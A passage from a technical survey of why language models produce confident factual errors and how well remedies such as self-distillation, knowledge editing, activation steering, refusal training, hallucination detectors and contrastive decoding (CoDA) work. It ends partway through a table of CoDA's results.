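Further training can create false associations as well as weaken them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model previously got right. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss.

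To find out why, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new names resembled real ones and by no more than 4 points when they were codes. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model might place Milan there too. The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name, so a simple shortage of capacity does not explain the difference.

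Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which a training step on a new fact also changes the logits for old subjects:

change in an answer's logit = step size × effect on that answer × overlap between the new and old subjects

The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names. In an experiment with 10,000 new places and four degrees of overlap, the loss of accuracy rose with the overlap, from 2.1 points at the lowest degree to 10.3 points at the highest.

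Their main remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy. While the model learns new facts, they penalise it for giving different output probabilities from the copy:

loss = ordinary prediction loss + λ × difference from the copy's output probabilities

Accuracy on old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method therefore suits developers who want to teach a format or style rather than facts.

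Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points under self-distillation, and 0.9 points when Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers. A language model acting as judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers to the comparison answers 52.3% of the time, and the standard model's 50.5% of the time. The main drawback of self-distillation is the extra computation, since the frozen copy also has to process every example. It also tends to preserve everything the copy has learned, including its false associations.

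*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links these hallucinations to changes in how much attention the model gives to a person's name. Adding a small number of known facts late in training helped restore the earlier attention pattern and reduced hallucinations.

### False reasoning steps that become learned facts

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the falsehoods it writes before reaching a right answer. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write several responses to a question and raises the probability of those that score above average, including any false statements in their reasoning. In an example from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, a model writes that Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest".

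Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models in this way. They took false statements from reasoning that led to right answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After the training step that rewarded these falsehoods, the models chose them 4.8 percentage points more often than before. For falsehoods the models had written about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. The models also became 7.2 points less likely to choose "none of the above" when the rewarded falsehood was among the options.

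Such errors were common, since about 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact. Choosing a falsehood from a list does not mean a model would state it unprompted, but the models also directly assigned a higher probability to the rewarded falsehoods.

The effect was strongest for hard questions, probably because of how GRPO scales its updates. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. If only one response in eight is right, it gets a value of 2.6, whereas if six are right, each gets 0.6. A falsehood in the only right response to a hard question is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly as one in a right response to the easier question.

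A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the increase by only about half a point. Atmakuru and Goyal gave this penalty a weight of 0.001, while Kaplan and colleagues used a weight of 1 for self-distillation. The training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a stronger penalty might protect the model better, though it would probably also slow the learning that developers want.

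### Editing a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes selected facts without a full round of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach, which locates where a fact affects the output and then alters the parameters there. In a standard test example, the aim is to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French, which is correct, to English:

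1. Find the token and layer that most affect the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Record k, the list of numbers that represents this token just before the layer's weights, W.
3. Use gradient descent to find m, an output from those weights that would make the model answer "English".
4. Change W so that it turns k into something close to m, while its outputs for a sample of unrelated text stay about the same.

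In the simplest version of step 4, another name represented by k′ receives this share of the same shift:

share = (k · k′) / (k · k)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 0.2 would move the other name's output a fifth as much as Darrieux's. Kaplan and colleagues found the same dependence on overlap in fine-tuning. The sample of unrelated text limits the damage, but it can't include every name.

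When asked to complete a sentence saying what Darrieux's native language was *not*, the edited models still answered "English", even when the researchers had made the edit with a sentence saying that her language was not English. All nine editing methods that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested failed on negated questions, on all four datasets. The edit seems to link "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words between them, so it can replace one spurious association with another.

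Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found other failures that earlier tests had hidden. Those tests fed the model the correct answer token by token and ignored anything it wrote after that answer, which gave success rates of about 96%. On realistic questions without this help, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7B's errors. Some edited models repeated the answer many times, and others added false statements after it. With ROME, a well-known editing method, Llama-3-8B's success rate fell from 78% to 56% when the model had to end its answer itself.

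The damage grows with the number of edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives these scores for Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT is a successor to ROME designed for many edits:

| Edits | ROME: edits that worked | ROME: unrelated answers preserved | MEMIT: edits that worked | MEMIT: unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 59.2% | 96.2% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 26.0% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
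| 100 | 33.8% | 10.3% | 93.2% | 30.0% |

Yang, Sun and colleagues measured an average edit success rate of 9% and an average score of 21% on unrelated questions after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Most of the 21% came from GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its edits worked. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that performance declines partly because each edit slightly changes the probabilities of other answers, and these changes add up.

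Newer methods cause less damage across many edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that after 2,000 edits, success on the first 100 had fallen by 53% under an earlier method, AlphaEdit, but by only 2% under its own. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept more than 96% of a model's general-ability score after 5,000 edits by changing a separate memory for short word sequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no systematic loss of fluency with up to 2,000 edits, although it made them all at once, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Even if a method preserved other facts better, the problem with negation would remain.

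### Steering the model while it writes

Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. One of the simplest, difference of means, works like this:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same instructions, with and without some quality.
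2. Run them through the model and average the activations at one layer for each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v.
4. While the model writes, add α × v to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength.

The researchers steered two Gemma models towards 500 concepts and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were and how fluent they were. These are the changes for Gemma-2-2B, with A-PSR as an example of a method that learns its direction through training and varies the strength from token to token:

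| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. A-PSR had a larger effect than written instructions, but every steering method that did so also caused more harm overall, on a score that also covered knowledge, reasoning and safety. With difference of means, the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58, when prompts were not in English.

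*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the benefit of steering levels off as its strength increases, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering reduced a coherence score to 49, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. Most of these experiments steered topics, moods or styles, so they give only indirect evidence about correcting factual errors.

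*H-Neurons* (2025) tries to control hallucinations more directly, by turning the activity of specific neurons up or down. To find these neurons, it trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from the activity of individual neurons and selected those with a positive weight, typically fewer than 0.1% of the total. The paper hypothesizes that these neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the model lacks a true answer.

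A follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that suppressing such neurons changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But it found that the selected neurons belong to larger groups with similar activity, and that no neuron was selected for all three question sets. These results show no single set of neurons that controls hallucination, and suppressing a general tendency to answer could also make the model withhold correct answers.

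### How selectively each method acts

Preference training can be selective because each pair includes the whole prompt, so it could teach a model to favor Elvis Crespo only when the description mentions New York. But if Elton John appears in the pairs only as a wrong answer, the model can reduce the loss just as well by making his name less likely everywhere. PretrainRL runs this risk because it rejects the same popular answers across a type of question, so its training set also needs questions for which those answers are correct. F-DPO targets false statements on every subject rather than any particular association.

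An edit has a narrower target, but that target may be the wrong one for overshadowing. The prompt describes Crespo without giving his full name, so an edit tied to that name might have no effect. An edit tied to *The Lion King* would probably also affect the question about who composed the songs. Steering with a fixed direction is even less selective, because it adds the same change regardless of what the prompt says about New York.

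Huang and colleagues designed an intervention specifically for overshadowing. It deletes each token of the prompt in turn to find the one that distinguishes the rare fact from the common one. It then replaces that token with a general word, such as "something", and compares the new prompt with the original. The method scores each connection between the model's components by how much it helps the model choose the rare answer over the common one, and removes those with scores near zero. It adjusts the cutoff until the remaining network separates the two answers as well as possible.

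For the Elton John prompt, this would ideally keep the connections that carry information about his birthplace. The change applies to one prompt, so it would not affect the question about the film's songs. However, the method needs a new search for every prompt, and Huang and colleagues developed it on models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. It also selects connections by their effect on a single choice between two answers, so it could remove others the model needs to write the rest of the sentence well.

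## Can a model leave out what it is unsure of?

If developers cannot remove a false association, they can try to keep the claims it produces out of the answer. They can filter answers by the probability the model assigns them or by whether it gives the same answer several times. They can also use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is wrong, or train the model to omit doubtful claims or say "I don't know". All of these methods need a signal that distinguishes a wrong answer, such as "Elton John", from a correct one.

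### Deleting the least certain claims

In a long answer, a model can drop single claims and keep the rest. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to write biographies at a requested level of factuality, such as 80% of the claims being correct. They made the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Mistral-7B writes a biography with no requirement.
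2. GPT-4 splits it into single claims.
3. Mistral-7B judges whether each claim is true or false. The probability of "True", relative to "False", is its confidence in the claim.
4. A program deletes the least certain claims one by one until Wikipedia supports the required share of those that remain.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

Gong and colleagues repeated this for ten levels, from 10% to 100%, and fine-tuned the model on 3,302 examples about 450 people. They chose which claims to delete by the model's confidence and used Wikipedia only to decide when to stop. After training, the model writes the shorter biography directly.

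They tested it on 183 other people. The table gives the share of biographies that reached the requested level:

| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt that states the level | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Same prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for more certainty did not help. After training, 23.6% of biographies at the strictest setting, 100%, contained only verified claims, compared with none before. Control is still weak, since more than four in five biographies missed the target when it was set to 80%. Someone who wanted at least 80% would do better to request 100%, because every fully verified biography also meets the lower target. Length may partly explain this, since a biography with four claims can be 75% or 100% correct but nothing in between.

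Gong and colleagues also plotted factuality against informativeness. At a given level of factuality, the trained model gave at least as much information as the untrained one with the same prompt. The two curves were close, and the clearest gain was at the strict end. However, they define informativeness in one place as the number of supported claims relative to length, and elsewhere as the number of all claims, right or wrong. Under the second definition, adding a false claim makes an answer more informative. Neither definition measures whether the model kept the most important facts.

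Deleting the claims a model is least confident in can also remove true ones. Suppose a draft has ten claims, eight of them true. The model gives one false claim a confidence of 0.30, the lowest in the draft, and the other 0.95, which is higher than for six of the true claims. If claims are deleted in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, the first deletion removes a false claim and raises precision from 80% to 89%. The next six remove true claims, and precision falls to 67%. The eighth removes the second false claim, leaving only two of the eight true claims. The early deletions will probably include rare facts such as Crespo's birthplace, because the model has weaker associations for them.

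Gong and colleagues did not measure fluency. They say that cutting claims from a finished answer can make the text less fluent. Training on paragraphs that GPT-4 had put back together should preserve fluency better.

### Why confidence misses dominant associations

A model's confidence in an answer reflects how strongly its associations favor that answer, whether or not they are spurious. Suppose a model is asked to name an obscure person and gives ten names a probability of 0.1 each. Two sampled answers will agree only 10% of the time. If the model instead gives one false name a probability of 0.9, two samples will agree about 81% of the time, just as they would for a correct name with the same probability. A filter that requires two matching answers therefore removes most errors when the probability is spread evenly over many names, but passes most errors when the model strongly favors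 one false name.

Cheang and colleagues measured this difference on the errors they had sorted by the strength of the association with the subject. They used a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Errors without a strong association | Errors with a strong association |
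|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The probes did somewhat better than probability on the strong associations, but not well enough to rely on. When the model has learned little about a person, the activations at the last token are similar across questions, so a probe can detect a pattern. The activations for errors with a strong association lack this pattern and look more like those for correct answers.

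Such errors may be common. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models each question three times and examined the questions they never got right. For example, one model said all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. At least two of the three answers matched in 59–77% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and 62–67% of Llama 3.1 8B's. That is far more than the one in six errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to a strong association, but matching answers are a looser criterion and don't show what caused the error.

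Disagreement among the answers detected the varying errors well (scores of 0.80 to 0.96) but hardly detected the repeated ones (0.34 to 0.55). Darshan and colleagues note that this result is partly circular because they had sorted the errors by agreement. When they instead compared the wording or meaning of the full responses, the gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined four common detectors on 16 models and likewise describes the detectors as detecting consistency rather than correctness.

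### Training a model to decline

Refusal training teaches a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 errors without a strong association, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers to keep. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to the same kind of error. It declined 28% of those that had led to strongly associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly.

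Training on the strongly associated errors worked little better, since the model then declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Applying the first set of rates to all 12,293 prompts in the study gives an idea of the overall effect:

| | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | about 2,470 |
| Wrong, strong association | 1,406 | about 1,010 |
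| Wrong, no strong association | 7,381 | about 1,330 |
| Right, among attempted questions | 29% | 51% |

If the model declined to answer when unsure, its wrong answers would fall by 73%, a large gain for a loss of 29.5% of the right ones. But strong associations would account for 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16%. A reader who trusted the model more because it sometimes declined would be more likely to believe these errors.

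According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), models still abstain poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, refusal training transfers poorly to new subjects, and later fine-tuning can weaken its effect. *TIAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead and reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned to decline unanswerable questions while keeping its accuracy on others. Unlike those unanswerable questions, which nobody could answer correctly, the question about the New York singer has a right answer that the model fails to give.

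### The surname experiment

Cheang and colleagues studied associations that the models already had, while Wang, Dong and colleagues created new ones so that they could vary their strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and an employer's city. They tied surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute tied to their surname. Otherwise, a program picked one at random from all possible values. If there were 100 cities, a ρ of 0.9 would give about 90% of the people with a surname the same birthplace.

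Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on 10,000 of these people, using 50 descriptions of each, and then on answering questions about half of them. To test detectors, they changed the middle names of known people to create strangers with familiar surnames, and asked the models for everyone's birthplace. The detectors used perplexity, entropy, attention and probes to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply at higher values, and most were unreliable at 0.9. As ρ rose, the models more often gave strangers the birthplace tied to their surname. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented people.

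For the refusal tests, the fine-tuning data also included questions about strangers with the answer "I don't know". Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters were then tested on known people and on new strangers. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and declined fewer questions about strangers. Larger models had both problems too.

Almost all of the lost recall came from models declining questions whose answers they had learned, and they made very few false statements about known people. The models probably declined these questions because a strong surname pattern makes known people and strangers harder to tell apart, so refusal training affects both. Refusal also did not spread from one attribute to another. For example, a model that had learned to decline questions about strangers' employers would still answer questions about their universities.

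In another version, the misleading cue was the wording of a question, because certain phrasings usually appeared in questions about a person's profession. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without this link but badly when the link was strong, and recall and refusals fell again.

The detection results depend on an unusual definition of hallucination, which counts any answer about a person the model has never seen, even though these people are invented and have no true birthplace. If ρ is 0.9, guessing a new person's birthplace from their surname will be right about nine times in ten, provided the person comes from the same population. The detectors therefore failed to separate memory from fairly good inference. This failure matters to anyone who wants a model to state only what it has learned. The results are weaker evidence about exceptions like Elvis Crespo, where the model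 has seen the right answer but the pattern suggests a different one.

### Co-occurrence in GPT-5 and other models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using questions from SimpleQA. Nobody can set ρ for these models, so they estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They took the model's most common answer in ten attempts, identified the people, places and other entities in the question and the answer, and calculated

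co-occurrence = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

Wang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by this score. In the groups with more co-occurrence, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers also tested the detectors from the surname experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, whose internal signals are accessible. All the detectors became less accurate as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. The evidence for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 covers only confidence and consistency.

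The score measures association reasonably well but *spurious* association poorly, because true answers also tend to appear alongside their subjects. For example, "Paris" often appears with "France", and a model should be more confident when it names Paris as the capital. A better test would compare the wrong answer's co-occurrence with that of the right one. Wang and colleagues do this for one question, about which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, whose co-occurrence with "computer scientist" is 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

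The formula also understates associations with rare subjects. If all ten articles that mention a person also mention an organisation that appears in 10,000 articles, the score is only 0.001. Wikipedia is also only a small part of these models' training data. The results fit the surname experiment, but they cannot show how much of the overconfidence comes from spurious associations.

### How chat training adds confident errors

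The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The pretrained models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the chat versions each gave 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. For Mistral-7B, the published counts imply that 4% of answers at this level of confidence were wrong before chat training and 25% afterwards.

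When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, the same false answer recurred in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy is a widely used detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC was 0.78 on the pretrained models and 0.51 on the chat versions.

The paper overstates its evidence when it attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters. When the researchers gave three chat models the plain prompts they had used for the pretrained ones, confident errors fell by 47% to 83%. These errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained models, so both the parameters and the chat format matter.

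Five remedies applied when the model answers, including warnings in the prompt, self-correction and a consistency check, removed at most about 8% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of correct answers. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore changed the training. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps rewarding a wider margin between preferred and rejected answers, whereas their version limits the margin according to how uncertain the model is. On Mistral-7B, this produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, with no loss on the reasoning tests they used. Lowering the model's confidence in an error doesn't correct it, but does make it easier for a filter to catch.

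### Detectors designed for confident errors

Asking the same question again leaves the misleading cue in place. Several methods from 2026 change the question instead. *Second Guess* (2026) adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and withholds the model's original answer if the model doesn't choose it again. This takes only two passes, but the model may well choose a strongly associated answer again despite the extra option. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that rephrasing the question removes from those that recur in any wording. If rephrasing removes the error, the model can already produce the right answer.

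*When the Wrong Key Wins* describes a detector aimed directly at dominant associations. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue and only Stewart fits the second, yet the model picks Clapton. The detector works in two stages:

1. It blanks out each keyword in turn and measures how far the model's preference between the two names shifts.
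2. It removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the remaining ones.

If "Warner Bros. Records" caused the error, removing it should change the model's answer to Stewart, and that answer should depend strongly on "All-Stars". If the model's original answer was correct, removing the decisive clue should leave the model uncertain. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns.

On Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists, this detector had an AUROC of 0.910 when Llama-3.1-8B had learned the relevant facts, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. On the full set, which included facts the model hadn't learned, it scored 0.794. A classifier trained only on scientists also worked on athletes, musicians and buildings. It was weaker on school mathematics, scoring 0.747 against 0.806 for the best alternative. Errors in mathematics may build up over many steps instead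 of coming from one keyword.

The paper attributes these differences to the kinds of error in each test, but that doesn't fit all of its results. The detector scored highest, 0.949, on the TriviaQA question set, although the researchers classed only 11% of the errors there as cases of a misleading cue overriding known facts. The method also needs access to the model's internals, a rival answer to compare and many passes per question. Testing only the most promising keywords reduces the passes needed with little loss of accuracy.

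Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add random noise to the model's representation of the question and measure how much this changes the gradient for the model's answer. They expect a large change for false answers that the model memorised from a few examples, and a small change for facts it learned in many contexts. On questions that two Llama models answered consistently, the method had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78. It outperformed every other detector they tested, though sometimes only slightly.

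This reasoning doesn't work well for dominant associations. A great many texts link "successful singer" and "El" to Elton John, while only a few may mention Crespo's birthplace. The method of Liew and colleagues could therefore flag "Elvis Crespo" and let "Elton John" through. They acknowledge that it may flag rare true facts as hallucinations, and they consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses.

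Other models can supply a signal that one model lacks. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, take two answers from each of five models of similar size instead of ten from one, and calculate

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between one model's answers and the other models' answers

This method counts both a model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with other models. Among the 5% of answers where a model was most consistent, wrong answers differed significantly more from other models' answers than right answers did. The method helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions, and needed no access to the models' internals.

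The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Darshan and colleagues found some support for this in two models that write by gradually filling in masked text. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to only 67. But models that learned from similar text may all associate the singer with Elton John, and their agreement would make the wrong answer seem more certain. The method can also penalize a correct answer that the other models miss. If one model correctly names Crespo and the other four name Elton John, the correct answer has the highest uncertainty of the five.

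## Does subtracting the dominant association while the model writes work?

A detector can flag "Elton John" as a doubtful answer, but it can't replace it with "Elvis Crespo". Contrastive decoding tries to make that correction while the model writes. The model scores the possible next tokens twice, once normally and once under conditions meant to make errors more likely, and a program subtracts the second scores from the first. An answer that depends on the false association should score well both times and lose its lead, while the faithful answer should score better in the normal pass and gain. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so correcting one answer need not affect the next.

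### Where the second set of scores comes from

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives a general formula:

new logit = normal logit + α × (normal logit − second logit)

Here α sets the strength of the subtraction. If α is 1, a wrong answer with a normal logit of 5 and a second logit of 6 ends up with 4. A right answer with a normal logit of 4 and a second logit of 2 ends up with 6, so it now ranks above the wrong one.

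The methods differ mainly in where they get the scores they subtract. According to *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), Li and colleagues started in 2023 by subtracting the scores of a small "amateur" model from those of a larger one. DoLa, from the same year, needs only one model because the scores it subtracts come from an earlier layer of that model. The idea is that later layers add much of the factual knowledge, so an answer that becomes likely only there has a better chance of being true.

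Other researchers deliberately weaken a model and subtract its scores from the original model's. In *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a model factually weaker by fine-tuning it on false examples that are hard to tell from true ones. They report better results on four hallucination tests. *DeCoRe* (2025) instead disables the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt.

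These methods subtract a general tendency to make mistakes, which may not include the association causing a particular hallucination. For example, if a small model links "successful singer" and "El" to Elton John less strongly than a large one does, subtracting the small model's scores will make his name more likely.

### How CoDA looks for the ignored word

CoDA, the decoding method that Zhang and colleagues designed for overshadowing, aims at a particular word in the prompt. One of their examples asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. A Qwen chatbot answered a similar question with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African". CoDA works as follows:

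1. Compute the next-token probabilities for the full prompt.
2. Mask one token of the prompt, such as "African", and compute them again.
3. Compare the two probabilities of each plausible token.
4. Combine the comparisons into an indicator of whether the model is ignoring the masked token. If it isn't, mask the next one instead.
5. Once the indicator identifies an ignored token, subtract the masked prompt's scores from the full prompt's.

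The comparison in step 3 is

change = log [ P(token given the full prompt) / P(token given the masked prompt) ]

The masked scores come from the same prompt with only "African" masked. Subtracting them ranks the candidates by how strongly each is associated with that word, instead of by how likely each is overall.

The indicator in step 4 is harder to follow because Zhang and colleagues' reading of its sign conflicts with their explanation of its parts. It adds up all the negative changes, then adds a reward for "escaping" tokens, which are plausible with the full prompt but not with the masked one. They explain that a negative change means the token fits the masked prompt better, which points to overshadowing, and that the reward measures how far other tokens escape it. A negative total should therefore mean that the model is ignoring the masked word, but they say it means no overshadowing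 and that a positive total means overshadowing. This statement may be left over from their 2024 version, in which a high score indicated overshadowing.

Reversing the sentence does not fully solve the problem. If the model ignores "African", both passes give the same probabilities and the total is zero. If the model takes the word fully into account, so that Bengio's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.02, his change alone is ln(0.02/0.40), or −3.0. Whether the total is negative then depends on the size of the reward. Anyone using CoDA would need to check how the program applies the indicator instead of relying on the published description.

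The indicator also doesn't distinguish words the model should have used from words it was right to ignore, such as "beautiful" in "Which beautiful city is the capital of France?"

Zhang and colleagues report that the indicator predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18% to 43% on tests in ordinary language, and just over 50% on random tokens. Asking the models beforehand whether they were confident had an accuracy of at most 5.3%.

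### Why subtraction needs a cutoff

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Treat each answer as a single token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities with and without "African":

| Next token | Full prompt | "African" masked | Full ÷ masked | Full² ÷ masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| An African researcher | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.50 |
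| "Sahara" | 0.04 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.32 |

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so CoDA ranks the tokens by the fourth column. "Bengio" drops to last place as intended, but "Sahara" comes first, and it doesn't answer the question. The word "African" makes "Sahara" eight times as likely, but the subtraction doesn't account for how unlikely it still is.

Contrastive decoding therefore usually comes with a plausibility cutoff, which discards every token whose probability in the normal pass is below a set fraction of the highest probability. With a cutoff of 0.2, a token needs a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06. This removes "Sahara" and leaves the African researcher with the highest contrastive score. With a cutoff of 0.4, the minimum is 0.12, which also removes the researcher and leaves only Bengio.

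The right setting depends on how strongly the model favors the wrong answer, and nobody knows that in advance. A strict cutoff removes the rare facts the method is supposed to recover. In the earlier example, where Elton John had a probability of 0.10 and Elvis Crespo 0.02, any cutoff above 0.2 would exclude Crespo. A loose cutoff lets in unsuitable words. CoDA uses 0.01, which would keep any token above 0.003 here, so it would write "Sahara".

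A weaker subtraction would also help. With α at 1, the general formula ranks the tokens by the last column of the table, and the researcher ranks first without any cutoff. CoDA's version corresponds to a very large α, at which a token's own probability hardly affects the ranking.

The same weakness could also make correct answers wrong. Suppose CoDA masks "beautiful" in the question about France and wrongly flags it as a word the model should have used. Paris has a probability of 0.95 with the word and 0.96 without it, a ratio of 0.99. Nice has probabilities of 0.020 and 0.010, a ratio of 2. Because Nice has the higher ratio and is above CoDA's cutoff in both passes, the model would answer Nice, even though it originally gave Paris a probability of 0.95.

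### CoDA's results

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B with three sets of questions. MemoTrap includes instructions to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". NQ-Swap supplies a passage in which the usual answer to a question has been swapped for another name, and the model should give the name in the passage. Overshadowing is their own collection of imbalanced facts. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected ones on four of the seven tasks:

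| Task | Llama: greedy | Llama: DoLa | Llama: CoDA | Mistral: greedy | Mistral: DoLa | Mistral: CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowing, times of events | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, random tokens | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

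The paper's headline figures are CoDA's largest gains over greedy decoding on each dataset: 13.1 percentage points on MemoTrap, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 27.9 on Overshadowing. They don't all come from the same model. The average gain across MemoTrap's four tasks was about 9 points for both models. CoDA beat greedy decoding, DoLa and three other methods on all seven tasks with both models. DeCoRe reports smaller improvements of 10.9% on MemoTrap and 5.5% on NQ-Swap, but the tests may have used different models and settings.

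Most of the errors on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap remained, and CoDA helped less as the imbalance in the training data grew. On random-token statements, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 version lowered Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate from 56.3% to 38.5% when the common facts outnumbered the rare ones by ten to one, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at a hundred to one. This fits how the method works, because the less a word affects the model's probabilities, the less information the subtraction can use, and it has none if the model ignores the word completely.

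To find out whether CoDA harms other answers, Zhang and colleagues ran five general tests on Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Greedy | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, factual questions | 22.1% | 24.3% |
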